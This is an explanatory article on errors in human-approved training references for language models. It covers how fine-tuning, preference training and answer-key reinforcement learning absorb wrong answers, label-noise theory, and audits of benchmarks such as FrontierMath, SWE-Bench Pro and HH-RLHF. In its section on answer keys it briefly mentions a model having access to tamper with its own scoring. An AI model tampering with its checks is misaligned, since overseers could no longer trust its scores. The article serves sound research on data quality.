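# Errors in trusted training data: how wrong human references shape AI models, and how they are found

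## How training methods use a trusted reference

A trusted reference is an answer, a ranking of answers or an answer key that people have approved and that a training method treats as correct. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use trusted references after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text from books and the internet. A pretrained model has broad knowledge but does not reliably answer questions well. Training with trusted references teaches it to do so, but also teaches it any errors the references contain.

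In one problem from SVAMP, a collection of elementary arithmetic problems, Allan comes to the park with 5 balloons, Jake comes with 6, and Jake buys 3 more there. The question is how many balloons Jake brought. The right answer is 6, but the stored answer is 9, probably because whoever wrote it included the balloons Jake bought at the park. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) report finding this error when they rechecked parts of fifteen popular test sets. In a test set, a mistake like this only distorts a score, but training sets contain such mistakes too. *RREDCoT* (2026) reports wrong stored answers in a set of mathematics problems for training reasoning models.

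Suppose the training set wrongly gives 9 as the answer to the balloon question, and the model on its own would usually give the correct answer, 6. Developers can use 9 as a demonstration for the model to copy. They can show the model both answers, with 9 ranked above 6. Or they can use 9 as the answer key, have the model attempt the question many times, and reward every attempt that ends in 9. All three methods train the model towards the wrong answer.

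A *reference error* is a case where the trusted reference differs from what is true or from what experts currently accept as correct. This includes outdated references, such as medical advice that was sound when it was written. The *error rate* of a dataset is the share of its references that are wrong, and it means little unless we know how the errors were found and what was counted. Vendrow and colleagues inspected by hand only the questions on which at least one of several leading models missed the stored answer, so they would have overlooked any wrong answer that all the models also gave. Among 300 SVAMP questions, they corrected 3 answers and discarded another 27 questions as badly written, so the error rate depends on whether those 27 count.

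### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model does not hold a single answer to a question. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$, and it writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it:

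$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. For the balloon question, a hypothetical model gives 90% of its probability to 6, 5% to 9 and the rest to other numbers. These figures illustrate what each method does with the stored 9.

### Demonstrations

*Likelihood training* raises the probability that the model gives to the reference answer. Its standard form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce them. For a prompt $x$ with reference answer $y^*$, the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

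$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

averaged over the dataset. With 9 as the reference, the loss on the balloon question starts at about 3.0, because the model gives that answer only 5%. It drops to 0.69 if training lifts the 5% to 50%, and to 0.05 at 95%. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, point out that the loss reaches its minimum when the model's distribution over answers matches that of the training data. If the data pair the balloon question only with 9, the minimum lies at 100% for 9.

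Demonstrations are usually longer than one number. If the stored text explains that Jake had 6 balloons, bought 3 and therefore brought 9, SFT raises the probability of the whole text, including the faulty step, the clear layout and the correct addition.

### Ranked pairs

*Contrastive training* raises the probability of one answer relative to another. It uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen ($y_w$, for "win") and the other as rejected ($y_l$, for "lose"). Traditionally, a person reads both answers and picks the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, the most common way to train directly on such pairs.

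DPO works through the *margin*, which is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one:

$$m = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $p_0$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training began. (The literature calls $p_0$ the "reference model", an unlucky name here, since it has nothing to do with a trusted reference.) The loss is then

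$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant that the developers set. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, fold $\beta$ into the margin itself, which changes the bookkeeping and nothing else. They also show that two related methods, IPO and SLiC, apply other functions to the same quantity.

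If 9 is the chosen answer and 6 the rejected one, the margin before training is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of 9 from 5% to 50% and lowers that of 6 from 90% to 45%, the margin becomes about 3.0, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.55. The margin would also grow if both answers became less likely, as long as the probability of 6 fell by a larger factor.

A ranking carries less information than a demonstration because it marks one answer as better than another without marking either as correct. A preference pair is therefore a reference error only if the order is wrong. Someone could sensibly prefer 9 with a clear explanation to 14 with none, even though both numbers are wrong. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a contrastive method from Chen and colleagues, builds its pairs from demonstrations and always ranks the stored answer above one from an earlier version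 of the model. For the balloon question, it would usually rank 9 above 6.

### Answer keys

In *reinforcement learning against an answer key*, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published training recipe, gave the approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the simplest version, the one that *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) uses for mathematics, the reward for an answer $y$ is

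$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ matches the key} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Tulu 3* gives a reward of 10, instead of 1, for an answer that matches the answer key, and subtracts a penalty as the model moves away from its starting point. For programming tasks, stored tests can replace the answer key.

The average reward is the probability that the model's final answer matches the key. For the balloon question, it starts at 0.05 and would reach 1 if the model always answered 9. Any line of reasoning that ends in 9 earns the full reward, but the model has to produce the 9 itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, draws a group of attempts and scores each against the group's average. In a group of eight, the imagined model has about a one-in-three chance of writing 9 at least once. If it never does, all eight attempts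 earn 0 and the group gives no training signal.

Errors in such a reward can come from sources other than a wrong key. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish four places where errors enter: the stored reference, the step that extracts and normalises the final answer, the checker or test suite itself, and any access that lets the model tamper with its own scoring. A checker that rejects "0.5" because the key is "1/2" is faulty even though the key is right. A key can also be correct but too narrow. One reading-comprehension question that Vendrow and colleagues examined has "Salma Hayek Pinault" as its only accepted answer, so a strict string comparison would reject "Salma Hayek". They did not count such cases as mislabelled, and the definition of reference error above also excludes them.

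### Who writes the references

Recent open models go through all three kinds of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the pipelines of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the same order. One model therefore learns from demonstrations, rankings and answer keys, which often come from quite different sources.

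Researchers tend to call demonstrations human data, but people write only some of them. Tülu 3's demonstrations draw on No Robots, which expert workers annotated, and Open Assistant, which volunteers created. But OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the solutions to about 220,000 of its mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs for another 35,000 coding tasks. These problems and tasks make up more than a quarter of the roughly 940,000 prompts in the fine-tuning mix.

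Rankings can be just as far from a human judgment. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every chosen answer and a much smaller one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected answer. This rule is sensible on average, but it ranks a pair backwards whenever the small model was right and the large one wrong. Even the data that Chen and colleagues describe as human-annotated may not all come from people. In one of their examples, the "ground truth" reply to a question about commuting in Southampton opens with a disclaimer about having no access to current data, which sounds much more like a chatbot than a person.

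"Trusted" describes how a training method treats a reference, regardless of who or what wrote it. Human approval may mean that an expert checked the reference, or only that someone judged the whole dataset good enough to use.

### Random error, systematic error and honest disagreement

A *random error* occurs regardless of an item's content, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button or a script swaps two labels. A *systematic error* recurs on items of the same kind. If the 9 in the balloon question were a typo, it would contain no pattern for a model to generalise. If the same author had instead added up every number in every question of this type, the wrong answers would follow a rule that a model could learn.

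In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research to classify labelling errors by source. Their examples come from a task in which people mark claims as true, false or unverifiable. Someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is marks the claim true on one pass and false on the next, perhaps from fatigue. This is situational noise, which behaves like random error. Someone without medical training marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false both times. Asking the same person again would not reveal this mistake, but asking a doctor would. The remaining source is the item itself, when its wording is ambiguous enough to mislead even careful annotators.

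For preference pairs, Im and Li formalise two kinds of noise. In the first, each label flips at random with a fixed probability $\epsilon$, whatever the answers contain. In the second, a label is more likely to be reversed when the two answers are closer in true quality. With their uncertainty parameter set to 1, annotators reverse about 12% of pairs whose quality differs by 2 units and about 45% of those that differ by 0.2. Errors of the second kind therefore depend on the answers' content, but they do not come from annotators following a wrong rule.

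It is rarely possible to tell from a single item which kind of error it contains. Vendrow and colleagues list two mistakes in counting days from the reading test DROP. The stored answers give 5 days for a fair that ran from 17 to 22 November (it lasted 6), and 12 days for the time from 29 September to 10 October (it is 11). People evidently make mistakes when counting days, but one answer is too low and the other too high, so no single faulty formula explains both.

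Some stored answers look wrong only because the question has more than one defensible answer. A problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, asks how many fish two people caught. The stored answer, 32, includes 15 starfish, so readers who do not count starfish as fish will answer 17. Another problem says that Erin, after scoring 14 points, has "three times more" points than Sara, who scored 8, and asks how many Erin had before. If the phrase means three times as many, Erin now has 24 and had 10. If it means 8 plus three times 8, she has 32 and had 18, which is the stored answer. On the data-sharing site Hugging Face, the user jonasmueller, in *Some bad data with wrong answers in this dataset*, gave this item as an example of a wrong answer, which seems too harsh. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026), by contrast, cites a statistics exercise whose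 stored answer is wrong on any reading. Event A has probability 0.8, event B has 0.5, and at least one of them occurs with probability 0.9. The stored probability that both occur is 0.9, but both cannot occur more often than B alone. The correct answer is 0.4.

In tasks such as judging whether a post is hateful, Chew and colleagues allow the true label itself to differ between annotators. Machine learning has long assumed a single correct label for each item, according to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), and researchers are still divided over whether to treat disagreement between annotators as information or as noise. In practice, the choice of training method partly decides this. If 70 of 100 annotators answer "32" to the starfish question and 30 answer "17", SFT on all 100 answers trains the model towards a 70–30 split between the two answers. An answer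 key that contains only "32" gives every "17" a reward of zero, the same as it would give an arithmetic mistake.

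## Why the training loss cannot tell a wrong reference from a right one

The losses and rewards above depend on the prompt, the stored reference and the probabilities the model assigns, not on the correct answer. Training on the stored 9 would lower the SFT loss by the same amount if Jake really had brought 9 balloons.

### Two worlds, one dataset

Suppose an annotator labels a photograph of a wild mushroom "edible". The label could be correct, or the mushroom could be poisonous and the annotator misled by a faulty field guide. The dataset is identical in both cases. Because a training method's result depends only on the dataset and the starting model, the same starting model leads to the same trained model in both cases. If that model answers "edible" with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ in the first case and at most $1-p$ in the second, so no method can be right more than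 half the time in both.

More photographs would not help if the annotator used the same field guide for all of them. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a general version of this limit for classification, where each item has one of $K$ possible labels. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of items for which the label that annotators most often give is wrong. Even with unlimited data, no method that learns from the labels alone can guarantee an error rate closer than

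$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\epsilon$$

to that of the best possible classifier. If $\epsilon$ is 10%, the gap is 5 percentage points with two labels, which is the coin toss again, and 9 points with ten labels. Simply treating every label as correct costs at most 10 points in the same situation, plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. In the worst case, then, clever methods for handling wrong labels can barely improve on plain training unless they bring in further assumptions.

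We cannot even tell from the labels how often annotators make mistakes. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give a numerical example that fits the mushrooms. If annotators label 70% of a group of similar-looking photographs "edible", perhaps all the mushrooms are edible and annotators get 30% of them wrong. Or perhaps only 70% are edible, and annotators mislabel 10% of the edible ones and 23.3% of the poisonous ones, which also gives $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.233 \approx 0.70$. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if different values of it would always produce different data. With one label per item and no other information, neither the correct answers nor the error rates are identifiable.

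### Why a test set from the same source does not help

Developers usually hold back part of a dataset and test the trained model on it. This shows whether the model has only memorised its training examples, but if the same people wrote both parts, both probably contain the same kinds of error. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, call it a fallacy to consider test labels correct because they come from the same distribution as the training labels.

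Suppose 10% of an answer key is wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that has also learned the errors can score 100%, although it answers only 90% of the questions correctly. More generally, if a model matches a share $a$ of the correct keys and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, its score is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,a + \epsilon\, b$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate of the key. The score rises with $b$, even though every match with a wrong key is a mistake. The last two rows of this table show how that can reverse the order of two imperfect models:

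| Hypothetical model | Correct keys matched | Wrong keys matched | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Has learned every error | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Right on 95% of all questions, copies no errors | 95% | 0% | 85.5% | 95% |
| Weaker, copies most errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

A model can score 100% on questions it has never seen only if the errors in the reference answers follow a pattern. Random typos are unpredictable, so they lower good models' scores without giving bad models a way to raise theirs.

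Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could reverse the ranking of models. They used the predictions of one model, ResNet-50, to find suspicious labels and had five crowdworkers check each. For 1,428 photographs, a majority of the workers preferred the suggested label. On these photographs alone, the large model NASNet ranked first of 34 models when scored against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The comparison probably favours the ResNet family, since a ResNet supplied the suggested corrections, but NASNet's first place on the original labels still means that it reproduced more of the mistakes than any other model. Across the whole test set the rankings hardly changed, because these photographs made up only about 3% of it.

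### What can break the tie

To separate the two worlds, a method needs some information that differs between them, or an assumption that rules one of them out. Known error rates are one possibility. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, study labels with two values, which flip at random at a rate that depends only on the true label. Suppose annotators mark 30% of edible mushrooms as poisonous and 10% of poisonous ones as edible. Write $\ell_E$ for the loss that the model's prediction would incur if the label were "edible" and $\ell_P$ for the loss if it were "poisonous". The corrected losses are

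$$\tilde\ell_E = \frac{0.9\,\ell_E - 0.3\,\ell_P}{0.6}, \qquad \tilde\ell_P = \frac{0.7\,\ell_P - 0.1\,\ell_E}{0.6}$$

An edible mushroom is labeled "edible" 70% of the time and "poisonous" 30% of the time, so its average corrected loss is $0.7\,\tilde\ell_E + 0.3\,\tilde\ell_P$. The terms in $\ell_P$ cancel, leaving $\ell_E$, as if every label had been right. The same happens for poisonous mushrooms. In tests on synthetic data, Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. But the correction needs a separate error rate for each true label and assumes that these rates apply equally to every item. If we know only that 10% of an answer key is wrong, we still can't tell which answers are wrong.

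If the error rates are unknown, researchers can estimate them from items whose correct answers are certain, called *anchor points*. If a mycologist vouches for 1,000 edible mushrooms and annotators marked 300 of them as poisonous, the error rate on edible mushrooms is about 30%. Often no such expert is available, so many methods use the items that a model most confidently assigns to each class. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) explains that the estimate fails if those items are not truly certain. With the error rates above, suppose only 90% of the mushrooms that the model most confidently calls edible are edible. Annotators would then mark $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 36\%$ of them as poisonous, and the method would estimate the error rate on edible mushrooms as 36% instead of 30%.

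Even real anchor points can mislead, because items whose answers are certain tend to be easy, and annotators may do much worse on the rest. When error rates vary from item to item, researchers have to assume more about where the errors come from. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024), for example, divides each item's features into those that determine the true label and those that contribute to errors. Its proof that the error rates are identifiable requires recovering the second group.

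Several independent labels for each item also help. In the example from Liu and colleagues, three annotators would all write "edible" for 34% of the photographs if every mushroom were edible, but for 51% in the other case. Liu and colleagues prove that three such labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates, provided each label meets a formal condition for being informative about the truth. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, drop that condition and require $2C-1$ labels per item for $C$ classes, which is also three for two classes but 19 for ten.

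Both results hold only up to a swap of the labels' names. If all the mushrooms in a group are edible and each annotator is independently right 70% of the time, the labels look exactly as they would if all were poisonous and each annotator were wrong 70% of the time. Choosing between these cases requires assuming that annotators are right more often than wrong on every kind of item, not merely on average. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) makes this condition explicit. Independence also matters, because three annotators who share a field guide provide little more information than one.

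A model's prior knowledge can also help reveal a wrong reference. The two-worlds argument assumed the same starting model in both worlds, but a model trained on accurate books about mushrooms would start out differently depending on whether this one is poisonous. In the balloon example, the imagined model favours 6 before training because it has learned arithmetic elsewhere. The loss still penalises it for disagreeing with the stored 9, so this knowledge helps only if some of it survives training or if someone compares the model's answers with the references. It also doesn't help if the pretraining text repeats the annotator's mistake. An outside check, such as a laboratory test of the mushroom, avoids that problem because its result does not depend on what annotators or authors believe.

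### When errors average out, and when they do not

Models trained on faulty labels often turn out more accurate than the labels, which seems to contradict all this. The explanation is that a correct answer can be the most common one even when most labels are wrong. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong and the errors spread evenly over the other $K-1$ options, the correct answer keeps a share of $1-\epsilon$ and each wrong answer gets $\epsilon/(K-1)$. The correct answer stays in front as long as

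$$\epsilon < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

If there are ten options and 80% of the labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly, the correct answer still has 20% of the labels and each wrong answer has about 9%. A model that learns these shares and gives its most probable answer will be right.

Real human errors are less evenly spread, but they can also average out. Zhu and colleagues examined a version of the image collection CIFAR-10 in which about 40% of the human labels are wrong. They estimate that the most likely human label is wrong for no more than about 4% of the images. A simple classifier trained on these labels, using features from a model that had learned without labels, reached 95.7% accuracy. But when they trained all of a large network on faulty labels, its accuracy fell as the error rate rose, because it fitted individual mistakes. Most training sets for language models store one answer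 per question, so errors have to average out across similar questions, and a model that memorises each answer separately doesn't benefit from this.

The model also has to give its most probable answer. Developers control this with a setting called *temperature*. The lower it is, the more often the model picks likely answers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model on chess games between players rated at most 1000 and another on games between players rated at most 1300. At a temperature close to zero, both models played at about 1500, because a low temperature acts as a majority vote among the players. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data.

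In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect using invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on the experts' statements answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. Abreu and colleagues add that people who are not experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote may not always work.

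Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, because the wrong answers all follow the same pattern. Suppose 2% of a training set consists of questions like the balloon problem, and their author answered each one by adding up all its numbers. The error rate is only 2%, but the data contains only wrong answers to this kind of question. A model could learn to answer these questions better from a dataset with 60% random errors.

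*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) compared random label errors with errors a model can imitate, using science questions. They trained a simple classifier on two sets of labels with the same error rate. When the errors were random flips, the classifier became substantially more accurate than its labels. The other set came from a weaker classifier that used only some of the same features, so the stronger classifier could imitate its mistakes perfectly. The stronger classifier gained little or no accuracy over these labels.

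Their main experiments look more encouraging. GPT-4 trained on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the accuracy gap between that weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. The weak model's errors were not random, but larger models copied them less than smaller ones did. One likely reason is prior knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes such gains to the two models knowing different things, so a student with 60% accuracy might reach 75% after training on the answers of a teacher with 70%.

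A model trained on human errors may be more likely to repeat them than one trained on a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that GPT-4 had not been pretrained to imitate weak models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A mistake that many people make is also likely to be in the pretraining text, so the model may have learned it before it sees the first reference. Size alone may not help. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of systematic bias in labels for Bengali social media posts, compared models from small networks to large language models. All did well on tasks where a default label dominated, but failed to learn the categories that human readers had identified.

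## How often trusted references turn out to be wrong

To learn how often references are wrong, researchers have mostly rechecked benchmarks, the test sets developers use to compare models. A benchmark is usually small enough to check, and a wrong answer in it distorts scores that companies advertise. Training sets are far larger and often secret.

The ImageNet errors described above come from a wider study, in which Northcutt and colleagues checked ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio. For each dataset, an algorithm called confident learning flagged suspicious labels, and crowdworkers checked all of these or a sample. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of five workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rates ran from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of 50 million sketches. The QuickDraw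 rate is extrapolated from a sample of 2,500 of the 6.8 million flagged sketches, and workers rejected the label on three quarters of that sample.

The 3.3% leaves out any errors among the labels that the algorithm did not flag, because nobody checked those. But it also includes items with no clear answer. Of the 2,916 ImageNet photographs whose labels failed the check, only about half had a clearly better label. Another 597 showed both the labelled object and the one the algorithm suggested, 293 showed neither, and the workers reached no majority on 598. The test set of IMDB film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, had 725 counted errors, but a majority of workers wanted to reverse only 173 labels, or 0.7% of all reviews in the set.

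### Audits of harder benchmarks

Benchmarks for today's models ask much harder questions, and recent audits have found far more errors in them. FrontierMath originally had 350 mathematics problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level, which expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, reported that when reviewers rechecked a random sample early on, they found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. The website systems-analysis.ru appears to describe the same check in more detail. It reports that 2 of 35 problems had wrong answers and another 6 lacked a necessary assumption, so almost a quarter of the sample needed fixing.

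Early estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath, a math benchmark, were too low. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. Problems in Tier 4, the hardest and research-level set, were no more likely to have errors than the rest. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in that tier and 128 of the other 300.

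The 42% covers more than wrong stored answers, because a problem can fail in other ways. The changelog of the old version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, describes three repairs from January 2026. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grading program, and another had a faulty problem statement. The third repair was to a public problem whose statement also contained a mistake. Several models had correctly solved that problem as written, but the stored answer was for the problem its author had meant to write, so it was a reference error for the question the models received.

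These repairs changed scores unevenly. When Epoch AI fixed the grader, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 gained credit for a Tier 4 problem they had already solved. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the other Tier 4 problem once its statement was correct. Tier 4 has 48 private problems, each worth about 2 percentage points, so two repairs could change a model's score by about 4 points on a test where Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 19%. Errors also affect judgments about what models cannot do. After allowing 10% for errors, Epoch AI had concluded that another 20% of FrontierMath was probably out of reach for the models of the time. Given the later audit, some of those problems may have looked too hard only because the answer key or the statement was wrong.

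In software benchmarks, the reference is usually a set of tests. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. A model reads a description of a feature and writes the code, which passes if it satisfies the stored tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

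The other 445 tasks never got this closer look, so the true share could be higher. The two results are also not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own opinion.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. Some tests accept incomplete work, but the agents found this to be the main fault in only 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Neither share is large enough to explain all the passes on broken tasks. The models probably also guessed requirements that the instructions left out, or remembered the original code.

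*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a somewhat lower figure. It covered the whole set and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. This count leaves out lax tests, and without those OpenAI's two figures fall to 23% and 25%, so the audits differ less than they seem to.

People had reviewed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand, but Useful Machines' *SWE-bench Verified benchmark ceiling* reports that OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). It withdrew that recommendation after the July audit.

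A rate like 59.4% applies only to suspicious items, and it depends on how good the model is. Suppose a share $b$ of a benchmark is broken, a model fails all of these items, and it passes a share $s$ of the sound ones. The share of its failures that come from broken items is

$$\frac{b}{b + (1-b)(1-s)}$$

When $b$ is 5%, only 10% of the failures of a model that passes half of the sound items are on broken items. For a model that passes 99% of the sound items, the share is 84%. Broken items can therefore make up a large share of strong models' failures even when they are rare in the whole test. In the knowledge test MMLU, for example, researchers found 63 wrong answer keys among 69 disputed questions, but they had started from 5,406 questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

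| Dataset | Who checked what | Share faulty | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten image, text and audio datasets | Crowdworkers, flagged items only | 3.3% on average | Lower bound, but includes unclear items |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, AI-assisted review | 42% | Share of problems corrected or removed |
| SWE-Bench Pro | AI agents and a researcher, 286 flagged tasks of 731 | 27.4% | Lower bound |
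| SWE-Bench Pro | Five engineers per task, same 286 tasks | 34.1% | Lower bound |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% | Rate among suspicious items, at least 16% of all 500 |

### The claim that a quarter of HH-RLHF is noise

The most quoted figure for preference pairs concerns HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot replies. Im and Li repeat a concern that it contains more than 25% noise, citing two papers. Both papers got the figure from disagreement between the stored labels and *reward models*, which developers train on preference pairs to score chosen answers above rejected ones.

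In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same pairs of chosen and rejected replies, in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's and averaged the difference over the ten models. The average was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs, so the models scored the rejected reply higher on average even though they had trained on the opposite label. Wang and colleagues write only that these labels may be incorrect.

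Some human preference labels are clearly wrong. In one example, a user asked how to study for a test efficiently. One chatbot reply was "That's a tough one" and the other was a paragraph of sensible advice. The crowdworker chose the first, and the models' average difference in score was −5.86. In another pair, where the user requested a running plan, both replies simply asked what kind of running or program the user wanted. The difference was 0.003, and ranking either reply first would not be a mistake.

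As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate part of the data. Its labels matched the crowdworkers' on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest scores and on 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest, so the scores evidently carry some information about label quality. But GPT-4 is also a model and may share the reward models' biases, such as a bias toward longer answers. The same caveat applies to their finding that reversing the labels of the lowest-scoring fifth made reward models more accurate, because they measured accuracy on data that GPT-4 had cleaned.

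The other paper, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), reports that over 25% of the data shows low or no agreement with a committee of reward models, though low agreement doesn't always mean that a label is wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that a different method, the confident-learning software Cleanlab, flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF. In the ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues checked, crowdworkers confirmed only 51% of such flags on average, with a range of 15% to 90% across datasets. If that range held for HH-RLHF, crowdworkers would confirm errors in between 6% and 35% of the dataset.

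Agreement between people gives another view. Wang and colleagues quote an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that two people each find it independently with probability $q$. They then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

An agreement rate of 63% gives a $q$ of about 0.755, or an error rate of about 25%, which happens to match the popular figure. But if the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%. If tastes split 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair, two people picked at random would also agree 63% of the time, even though neither had made a mistake. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which explanation is correct.

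Reviewers contradict each other less often when they can call a tie. For *RRHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged the same 30 pairs of answers to HH-RLHF prompts. On average, two reviewers gave the same verdict on 57.7% of the pairs and contradicted each other on only 15.6%. On the rest, presumably, one saw a tie where the other had a preference. For *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of its authors compared 200 pairs of answers and agreed on 78.0%. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.527. Both samples are small and consist largely of newer models' answers, so they show how hard such comparisons are but don't measure the accuracy of the stored labels.

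*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) randomly reversed growing shares of the labels in several preference datasets. The predictions of reward models trained on HH-RLHF became uncertain sooner than those of models trained on most of the other datasets, which could mean that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier from the start. But many HH-RLHF pairs also contain similar replies, far more than in UltraFeedback, one of the other datasets tested, and a model can learn little from such pairs however they are labelled.

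Studies differ on how many pairs are too close to rank. Wang and colleagues classed about a fifth of the data as having almost no difference between the replies. The cleaned version described in *Elephant in the Room* (2024) leaves out only 3% of the training pairs as too vague to rank.

The 25% is the share of pairs whose stored label conflicts with the preference that reward models learned from the whole dataset. It includes plain mistakes, close calls and minority tastes, in unknown proportions. These are hard to separate afterwards because of how preference data is usually recorded. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the two replies and one label, but nothing about the rater's state.

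### From benchmarks to training sets

A benchmark's error rate applies most directly to training questions from the same source. Northcutt and colleagues report ten error rates, three of which cover whole datasets because those datasets have no separate test set. The three rates are 1.5% for Caltech-256, 10.1% for QuickDraw and 3.9% for Amazon Reviews.

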